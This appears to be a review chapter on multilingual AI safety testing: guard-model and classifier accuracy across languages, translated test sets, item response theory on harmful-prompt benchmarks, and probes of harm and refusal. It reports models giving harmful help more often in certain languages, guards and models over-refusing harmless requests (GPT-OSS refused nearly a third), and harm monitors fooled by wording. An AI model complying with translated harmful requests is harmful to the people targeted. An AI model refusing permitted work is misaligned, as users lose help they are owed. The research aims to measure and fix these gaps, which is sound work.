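Sabadin and colleagues used HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck to test whether five open systems could tell implicit hate (138 to 145 messages per language) from harmless look-alikes, such as counter-speech. None of the eleven languages is strictly low-resource, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

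Besides the HurtLex keyword list and the toxicity classifier, they tested three guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. The table shows AUC for seven of the languages. It shows balanced accuracy instead for individual native speakers and for the keyword list, which gives no scores.

| Language | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
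|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Dutch | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin letters) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

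The systems fell reliably short of the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the annotators did poorly. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, where the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

The keyword list and the toxicity classifier performed close to chance in every language, and the classifier did worst in English. More data in a language evidently doesn't help if a system relies on the wrong features.

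In nine of the languages, average AUC was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for two larger models, the 8B version and PolyGuard. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, all three stayed near chance, although both languages are among the 17 in PolyGuard's training data. The gap between the best and worst language therefore grew from about 0.2 for the small model to about 0.3 for the larger ones. An operator who looked only at average performance would see a clear improvement and might not notice that performance in Arabic and romanised Hindi had barely changed.

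Sabadin and colleagues tested the guard models outside their intended task, on isolated statements, most of which contained no request. This may explain some of the over-flagging. PolyGuard, for example, flagged at least 57% of the harmless messages in every language. But the task mismatch doesn't explain why a model could rank the same kinds of message fairly well in nine languages and almost at random in two. Unclear messages don't explain this either, because native speakers could tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

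The classifiers also made different errors in the two weak languages. In romanised Hindi, the 8B Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of harmless messages, its lowest rate in any language, but missed 77.1% of implicit hate, its highest. An audit that reported only false positives would have ranked Hindi speakers as the best treated. PolyGuard made more of both errors in Arabic than in the nine stronger languages. It flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic messages, its highest rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of implicit hate, compared with at most 5.7% in those nine.

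The experiment can't show whether the difficulty with Hindi comes from the language or the script, because the suite contains no Hindi in its native script. The toxicity classifier's AUC for romanised Hindi was 0.64, its highest for any language, so a machine can classify this text better than chance.

Sabadin and colleagues' ties to Tuteliq give them an interest in showing that current systems are inadequate. But they did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released every system's output for each message so others can check the results.

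### One threshold for many languages

A fixed threshold can produce opposite errors in two languages even if a classifier ranks messages equally well in both. Suppose that the scores of harmless messages in language $\ell$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\ell$ and a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful messages score higher by $d$ on average, with the same spread. With a threshold $t$, the error rates are

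$$\text{false-positive rate} = \Phi(\mu_\ell - t), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi(t - \mu_\ell - d),$$

with $\Phi$ again the standard normal distribution function. The AUC depends only on $d$, so it is the same in both languages. But if the classifier gives higher scores to everything in one of them, $\mu_\ell$ rises there, which increases the false-positive rate and lowers the miss rate.

A classifier with $d = 1.19$ has an AUC of 0.80. If harmless messages in one language score 1.5 below the threshold on average, the classifier flags 7% of them and misses 62% of harmful ones. If harmless messages in another language score at the threshold on average, it flags 50% of them and misses 12% of harmful ones. Speakers of the first language get little protection and speakers of the second lose half of their harmless messages, although the classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless messages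 equally well in both.

The toxicity classifier in the eleven-language experiment behaved similarly. Its typical scores for harmless messages varied enormously between languages, and where it flagged more of these messages, it tended to miss less hate. The rank correlation between the two error rates was −0.73, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings of the languages. For the keyword list, it was −0.91. The list has no threshold, but differences in how well it covered each language had the same effect. It flagged 53% of harmless English messages and 4% of Arabic ones, and missed 61% of implicit hate in English and all of it in Arabic.

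PolyGuard made more false positives and more false negatives in Arabic. A misplaced threshold can't explain both increases, since moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

The same threshold can be stricter in one language than in another, even when both have plenty of data. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, collected German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions with Perspective. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets, the median German score was 0.085 higher than the score of the same tweet in English. Few tweets score near the top of the scale, so a modest shift can multiply the number above a high threshold. A site that removed tweets scoring above 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many in German as in English.

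The translator might have softened the insults, which would make the English versions less toxic. Nogara and colleagues therefore also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and again the German versions scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher than English ones too, although encyclopedia text is rarely abusive in any language. A few exact scores recurred so often that they made up more than 10% of all German scores, which suggests a fault in the model. Perspective's developers may have changed the model since the team collected the scores in 2022 and 2023.

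Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tested a shared confidence threshold in African languages. They classified news topics and the sentiment of tweets rather than harm, but moderation systems commonly work the same way, with a classifier labelling the texts it is confident about and sending the rest to a person. They set one threshold for all languages together, aiming for 90% reliability, and met that target on average. But the classifier was right on only 79.5% of the Somali news articles it labelled without human help.

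A separate threshold for Somali raised this to 94.4%, but people then had to read 42.9% of Somali articles instead of 9.5%. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough to set such thresholds, so the labelling took far less work than the extra reading.

Their classifier did worst on tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, which were not in its training data. Under the shared threshold, it confidently labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya ones. It was right 34% and 38% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. With separate thresholds, it passed at least 95% of the tweets in both languages to a person. A threshold can stop a classifier from acting on text it can't read, but doesn't improve its ability to classify that text.

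*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) points out that a system with thresholds checked only in English gives speakers of lower-resource languages less reliable decisions, with nothing in its output to warn the operator.

### Guard models in ten African languages

Azime and colleagues tested languages with far less data: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. They used a language model, Grok 3, to write scenarios set in countries where people speak these languages, and native speakers judged whether the scenarios were realistic. For each scenario, Grok 3 then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts in English. The researchers used Google's translation service to translate the prompts into the African languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The test set has about 1,000 prompts per language.

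In one scenario, fraudsters pose as aid agencies for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The user in a safe prompt asks how to register a charity there. In an unsafe prompt, the user asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. The prompts share a setting but very little wording, so they are much easier to tell apart than the look-alikes in HateCheck. A system could pass by recognising the word for "phishing", so a high score is weak evidence that it understands intent. A low score suggests that it can barely process the language.

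Nearly half of the guard models had a weighted F1 score of 53.1% or less. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "safe" and "unsafe", weighted by how common each label is. Random guessing would score about 50%, since half of the prompts are safe. Larger models weren't reliably better, as the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma outscored the 27-billion-parameter one.

General language models did much better. The best open model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen with further training on African languages, scored 90.6%. The closed models generally did well too, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

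Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing unsafe prompts, while the other guard models erred mostly by flagging safe ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that a guard may over-flag if its developers treat other languages mainly as disguises for harmful requests, because it can learn to treat the language itself as a warning sign.

Azime and colleagues also asked the systems to sort prompts into ten categories of harm. The best general models reached an average F1 of 54%, and no guard model exceeded 33%. Many prompts fit more than one category, and annotators had to choose the most apparent one, so some of these errors are probably disagreements about where a prompt belongs.

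### Harmless replies that aren't refusals

A chat model can fail to help with a harmful request because it recognised the harm, or because it couldn't write a usable answer in the language. Azime and colleagues call the second case incidental non-assistance. Both look safe to a tester who counts only harmful answers.

A low rate of harmful answers in a low-resource language may not last, because it can rise as a model becomes more fluent, even if the model is no more willing to help. In an invented example, a model receives 100 harmful requests in Twi. It refuses 40, helps with 10 and answers the other 50 with text too garbled to use, so its harmful-answer rate is 10%. A later version writes fluent Twi and helps with one in five of those 50 requests, the same share as the old version helped with among the 50 it answered clearly. The harmful-answer rate is now 20%.

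To distinguish the two outcomes, Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, another language model, judge the replies. They told it not to count an incoherent or irrelevant reply as evidence of safe behaviour. It scored each reply on risk handling, language quality and other criteria. The table shows average scores out of 100 for six of the ten models, on the African-language prompts and their English versions.

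| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

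The model with the best language quality also had the best safety score, partly because garbled replies count against safety under the instructions. So the fall in Llama 3.1's safety score from 76.0 to 32.2 doesn't mean that it gave harmful help that much more often.

The open model AfriqueQwen3.5 9B scored 90.6% at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, but its replies in African languages scored only 55.1 for safety. Classifying a request as harmful is evidently easier than responding well to it, so an operator can't infer one ability from a test of the other.

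The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a possible source of error. It belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model and may have favoured that model's style. Human reviewers checked its labels only in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, and agreed with 87% to 96% of them. They did not check Twi or Wolof, where text is scarcest. Other models' safeguards made them less usable as judges. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave no judgement on 5% of the unsafe prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages.

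### When English is the weaker language

Several models are no easier to misuse after translation, which suggests that safety training can work beyond English. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, into up to 60 languages. The table shows how often six open models complied with the original and translated requests, and how often they refused harmless prompts built from the same templates.

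| Model | Harmful help, English | Harmful help, translated | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

A test in English alone would have rated Olmo among the safest of these models and Llama the least safe, but Olmo did worst on the translated requests. GPT-OSS resisted nearly all the harmful requests but also refused almost a third of the harmless ones. The true rate may be lower, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the dataset's "harmless" labels and thought some of those prompts could be harmful in certain contexts.

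*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found the same variety among closed models. Of the 61 model configurations it tested in ten languages, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Some of these models may only look safer in translation because they understand the request less well or write a less useful answer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tried to reduce this problem with Llama 3.1 8B by focusing on 75 requests that the model could attempt in all six languages tested. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other five languages (9.3%) were unsafe.

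The reported p-value of 0.0013 is probably too small, because the calculation assumes that the 375 prompts are independent, but they are 75 requests, each in five languages. A small guard model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six behind the highest rate, 24% for one group of Yoruba prompts. Azime and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt such labels.

### Translated and native test sets

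Most of these tests rely on translation, which keeps the request the same in every language, so any difference in results should come from the language. But translation also keeps the assumptions about harm behind the English test. A test translated from English will not include a scam that depends on a local payment service or an insult that exists in only one region. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) contrasts translated sets such as XSafety and MultiJail with the Aya red-teaming prompts, which people wrote in eight languages and labeled as global or local harms.

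Machine translation is also least reliable in the languages where testers need it most. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate dialogues and safety policies into eleven African languages, then used an automatic check to score the results out of 100. In Igbo, the dialogues averaged 92 but the policies only 43. In Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, both were close to zero, and the team dropped the language. The team also discarded any policy-dialogue pair in which either part scored below 70, which left 98 of 388 pairs in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. They based the cut-off on checks by one native speaker in each of four languages, who read 20 pairs.

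A bad translation can skew test results by hiding the harm in a request or by making a harmless request seem harmful. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers traced some of the most extreme results to severe mistranslations in MultiJail, one of the most widely used multilingual test sets.

*UbuntuGuard* is useful because it separates local content from local language. Its dialogues were developed from questions by African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts, and Abdullahi and colleagues tested systems on them both in English and in translation. Each system had to decide whether a chatbot's replies broke a written policy. The table gives F1 scores with everything in English, with only the dialogue in an African language, and with both the dialogue and the policy in an African language.

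| System | All English | African-language dialogue | African-language dialogue and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The general models handled African subject matter almost perfectly in English, so their lower scores after translation must come mostly from the language or the quality of the translation. However, the dialogues may have been easy, since language models wrote those too.

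Llama Guard and PolyGuard apply their own fixed rules, which explains their weak scores even in English. About half of the dialogues break their policy, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 67, higher than either guard's score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the operator supplies. When everything was in an African language, the 120-billion-parameter version did worse than the general model it came from, but the 20-billion version did slightly better than its general counterpart (78.3 against 75.4). Specialised safety training therefore doesn't always weaken a model in other languages.

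Neuwinger and colleagues tested local content by replacing generic harmful terms in translated requests with local ones, such as the name of an extremist group from the region. The local versions were no more dangerous overall. On the HarmBench requests, five of seven models complied with them less often than with the plain translations.

But the two versions exposed different failures. With the rest of the wording fixed, only 40% to 45% of the requests that got a harmful answer in either version got one in both. About 45% of the remainder, or roughly a quarter of all the failing requests, failed only with local terms, so a tester who used only generic terms would have missed them. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with local knowledge, because models often comply with one wording and refuse another, so any second set of terms would have turned up new failures.

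Models' internal representations also suggest that language matters more than local detail. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that models represent literal and localised prompts in the same language very similarly, but both are only weakly connected to the patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

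Translated tests may also overstate how well guard models perform. Sabadin and colleagues note that the multilingual training data for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard comes largely from machine translation of English safety data. Machine-translated test prompts probably resemble that data more than what people write to each other. A guard could do well on translated Hausa but badly on Hausa group chats with slang, English words and informal spelling.

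Native speakers can write tests that avoid this, and some now exist for lower-resource languages. SEAHateCheck found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog and persistent trouble with implicit hate. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages with labels from native speakers, also found that performance depended heavily on the language. But as with Multilingual HateCheck, scores from different languages are hard to compare.

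A tester can get some of the benefits of both methods by translating from the low-resource language into English instead, as Nogara and colleagues did with German tweets. The low-resource messages are then real ones, and the English translations serve as the comparison. Any awkward phrasing ends up in English, which classifiers handle best and for which it is easiest to find someone to check the translation.

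## Finding the cause of a failure in another language

If a model gives unsafe answers more often in Swahili than in English, the failure rate alone doesn't show why. The model may have had little safety training in Swahili, Swahili may be harder for all models, or a few badly translated prompts may account for the whole difference. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Max Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University, tries to separate these causes with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing.

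### Ability and difficulty

A pupil's exam result depends on the pupil's ability and on how hard the questions are. If many pupils answer the same questions, a statistician can estimate both, because a hard question is hard for most pupils and an able pupil does well on most questions. Zhang and colleagues treat language models as the pupils, harmful prompts as the questions and safe answers as the correct ones. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

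$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(A_{jL} - D_{iL})\big), \qquad A_{jL} = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad D_{iL} = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL},$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. $A_{jL}$ is the model's ability in that language, and $D_{iL}$ is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model answers safely half of the time.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
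| $\theta_j$ | How safely model $j$ behaves in English |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this particular model is in language $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard prompt $i$ is to answer safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder language $L$ makes every prompt for every model |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | How much harder prompt $i$ is in language $L$ than its English difficulty and the general effect of the language predict |
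| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply prompt $i$ separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the baseline, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero there.

Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and a tester gives it ten prompts, each with an English difficulty of 0 and an $\alpha$ of 1. In English, the probability of a safe answer is $\sigma(2)$, or 88.1%, so 11.9% of answers are unsafe. In language A, every prompt is one unit harder. In language B, eight prompts are exactly as hard as in English, but two have a gap $\tau$ of 3.9.

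| Language | Added difficulty | Unsafe answers, eight prompts | Unsafe answers, other two | Unsafe answers, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| A | $\gamma = 1$ | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| B | $\tau = 3.9$ for two prompts | 11.9% | 87.0% | 26.9% |

The overall failure rate is the same in A and B, but in A the model is less safe on every request, while in B it is as safe as in English except on two prompts. An investigator should start by reading those two prompts. The model would also fail 26.9% of the time in A if it alone were weak in that language ($\delta = -1$). Only results from other models could distinguish this from a language that is hard for all of them.

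Estimating the parameters from real answers is harder, because different combinations of values predict the same results. If every prompt is one unit harder in Thai than in English, $\gamma$ could be 1 or every $\tau$ could be 1. Zhang and colleagues assume that most gaps are close to zero. They also choose 40 "anchor" prompts that seem to behave alike in all ten languages, and hold the gaps for those prompts near zero. In simulations that resembled the real data, up to 27% of the chosen anchors had gaps. In the worst case, where half of the prompts had gaps and every gap made a prompt harder, 60% of the anchors had gaps, which is worse than choosing at random.

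A similar ambiguity affects $\gamma$ and $\delta$. Lowering $\delta$ by one for every model predicts the same answers as raising $\gamma$ by one, so a weakness that all the tested models share could appear as a low $\delta$ or a high $\gamma$.

### Models that were least safe in English

The experiment used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts, each written in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four levels of randomness. Each of the resulting 61 configurations answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million answers.

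GPT-5.2 graded the answers, counting refusals and answers too general to act on as safe. Two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe labels on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300 answers, although they relied on Google Translate for several of the languages.

The equation predicted held-out results with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 without $\tau$, so the prompt-specific gaps are more than noise.

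All 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as one would expect from most earlier research.

The 22 configurations come from only six models, so they are not 22 independent pieces of evidence. Still, if chance determined each model's worst language, English would be the worst for only one or two of the 16. The difference was also large in Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

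Bad translation doesn't easily explain this reversal, because poorly translated prompts tended to get slightly more unsafe answers, which would make English look safer. When the team repeated the experiment with XSafety, another translated test set, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer were, and eight GPT configurations now were. Whether a model is least safe in English evidently depends on the prompts as well as the model.

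### Refusing or failing to understand

Grok might have looked safer in Bengali only because it understood the requests less well. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, check Grok's answers for signs that Grok had not understood the language. GPT-4.1 mini found such signs in 2.2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, with the highest rate, 4%, in Javanese. Excluding these answers raised the unsafe rate in Javanese only from 15.4% to 16.1%, and the unsafe rate in English remained 6 to 10 percentage points higher than in the three low-resource languages.

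The check could detect only obvious failures to understand, such as a request for a translation or an answer on an unrelated topic. It counted any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so if Grok had recognised the word for "bomb" and refused without following the rest of the sentence, the check would have recorded that it understood.

Other models have much more trouble understanding requests, as Azime and colleagues found when they separated refusals from unusable replies in African languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages, while refusals stayed near 25% and failed attempts to answer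 rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In larger and closed models, by contrast, most harmless outcomes were refusals in every language.

Grok rarely showed obvious incomprehension, which suggests that poor comprehension is not the main reason for its results. However, nobody ran the same check on the DeepSeek and Claude configurations that were least safe in English.

### Translation, culture and type of harm

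Across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps (the correlation was about −0.10, which squares to 0.01). Bad translation could still have caused some of the largest gaps, because a few very bad translations barely affect a correlation over thousands of prompts.

Native speakers rated 945 prompts translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible. Six of these were among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, compared with two expected by chance. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine. In Chinese, a prompt about drugging someone's drink had become a question about how to drink it secretly. Answering the mistranslated question may be harmless, so the unsafe rate on these prompts is a poor measure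 of the model's safety.

The 100 largest gaps seemed to cluster in categories of physical harm. They averaged 4.0 for theft and 2.7 for weapons, compared with 2.2 for discrimination. Zhang and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

But the theft result depends heavily on one prompt, a question about hot-wiring a car. It accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries, with gaps of up to 8.6, and native speakers rated its Bengali and Chinese translations as poor. The other ten entries average about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. Fraud, which is not a physical harm, averaged 2.8. Weapons and violence account for many of the largest gaps, but there is only weak evidence that physical harm is the reason.

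Cultural differences may explain some of the gaps that translation cannot. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme gaps, and judged that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch. One was a request for a named American's social security number, an identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries. They did not check prompts with small gaps for mismatches, which may be just as common there.

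### Does safety fade with language resources?

The amount of text in a language affects what a model can understand and write, but companies also choose what a model should refuse and in which languages to train it to refuse. If safety depended only on the amount of text, every model family should be safest in English, and Bengali should do worse than Italian, but the results for Grok contradict this. Llama 3.3 also complied with harmful requests more often in English than in translation when Neuwinger and colleagues tested it.

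Scarce data seemed to make models less predictable. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of the prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also more likely to answer the same prompt safely on one attempt and unsafely on another when it was in a low-resource language. Testing each prompt only once is therefore less reliable in these languages, even where the average failure rate is no higher.

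These findings may not apply to current models, because most of those tested were smaller commercial versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several Gemini Flash models, which more capable ones have since replaced. The prompts came from English speakers, so they leave out many local harms. Some prompts are also not harmful, such as a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly benign.

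When the team refitted the equation with each of the other nine languages as the reference, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The prompts with the largest gaps were less consistent. Two top-100 lists based on different reference languages shared only about 55 prompts on average, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing a failure to one particular prompt.

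### What a probe can establish

Item response theory can locate a failure in the model, the language or the prompt, but a large $\tau$ is only the part that the other parameters don't explain. To find out whether a model recognised the harm in a request, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. A linear probe computes

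$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, training sets the values of $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an accurate probe is evidence that the activations contain information about the property. If a probe is inaccurate, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to find it. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing the activations or the concept and observing what the model does.

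Another problem is that a probe for harmfulness is itself a harm classifier, with activations as input instead of words, so it can learn trigger words and typical phrasing, as a toxicity scorer can.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed this in English. The team's probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same sources as their training data, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The team then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When the team also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

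*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes in five models on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation uses much of the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack. The probes had AUCs of at least 0.996 on ordinary test data, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the 70 main pairs. With thresholds set on the ordinary data, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

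New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs could recover the distinction in all three models tested, so the earlier probes' failures don't prove that the models lacked it. A probe's results depend on its training examples, and a probe can separate easy examples by wording alone.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

A model may comply with a request that it represents as harmful, or refuse one that it represents as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of both in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations just before the model's reply. A short, fixed piece of text that marks the end of the user's turn separates the two points.

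At the end of the request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. They asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, and shifted its activations while it processed them. Shifting towards the harmful group tended to change the answer from "no" to "yes", but shifting towards refusal did not. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because changing the representation changed the model's answer.

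*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested the separation in 15 models, using requests that one model refused and another answered. If a measure reflected a model's plan to refuse, it should be higher for the requests that model refused. The measure was largely independent of the model's decision at the end of the request but followed it closely just before the reply.

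But the measure taken at the end of the request did badly when Mishra and colleagues tested it on prompts with new wording, persuasive framing or other disguises. In every model, a classifier based on word frequencies ranked the prompts better than the detector Zhao and colleagues built from their finding. More flexible probes did about as well as text-only classifiers trained on the same examples. The models seem to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, but there is no sign in these results that the representation contains more about harm than an ordinary text classifier could learn from the wording.

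### One representation for many languages?

If a model represents harm in the same way in every language, a probe trained in English should also work in Swahili. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested this with three open models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they were not refusing indiscriminately.

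Aziz and colleagues then used prompts in ten high-resource languages to find the direction in which activations for harmful and harmless prompts differed on average. They scored other prompts by their position along this direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model usually failed to refuse. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages and were less likely to reach the range associated with refusal. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it.

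In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) object that the harmless prompts in that test were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They trained probes on English activations and tested them in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless prompts and then with XSTest. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The table shows AUC for the models Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

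| Language | Qwen, unrelated harmless prompts | Qwen, look-alikes | Aya, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probe seems to work almost perfectly in every language on unrelated prompts, but on look-alikes it is close to guessing in Amharic. Part of its success on unrelated prompts may come from cues that have nothing to do with harm, since prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on those prompts and 0.53 on the look-alikes.

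Translation could explain some of the decline. Balani and Panda translated the prompts by machine, translated them back into English and scored how closely the result matched the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores, but the AUC in Qwen fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two. This suggests that translation quality doesn't explain the difference, but the evidence is limited because the score measures overlapping characters. A harmless look-alike may differ from a harmful prompt by one important word, and losing that word in translation would barely change the score.

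How the model splits words into tokens could also matter. Qwen needs about eight tokens for each English word's worth of Telugu, and rare fragments may carry less meaning. Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic but did far better, so token count can't be the whole explanation. After Balani and Panda allowed for both translation and tokens, the link between a language's resources and the decline was no longer statistically significant. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of resources, translation and tokens.

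The low score in Amharic also doesn't show that Qwen has no representation of harm in that language. The probe wasn't trained on Amharic, so Qwen might represent harm in a form that a probe trained on English can't detect. Training a second probe on Amharic look-alikes would help to show whether the representation is missing or takes a different form. A probe for an unrelated property, such as whether a request concerns food or travel, would show whether the problem is specific to harm or affects comprehension of Amharic in general.

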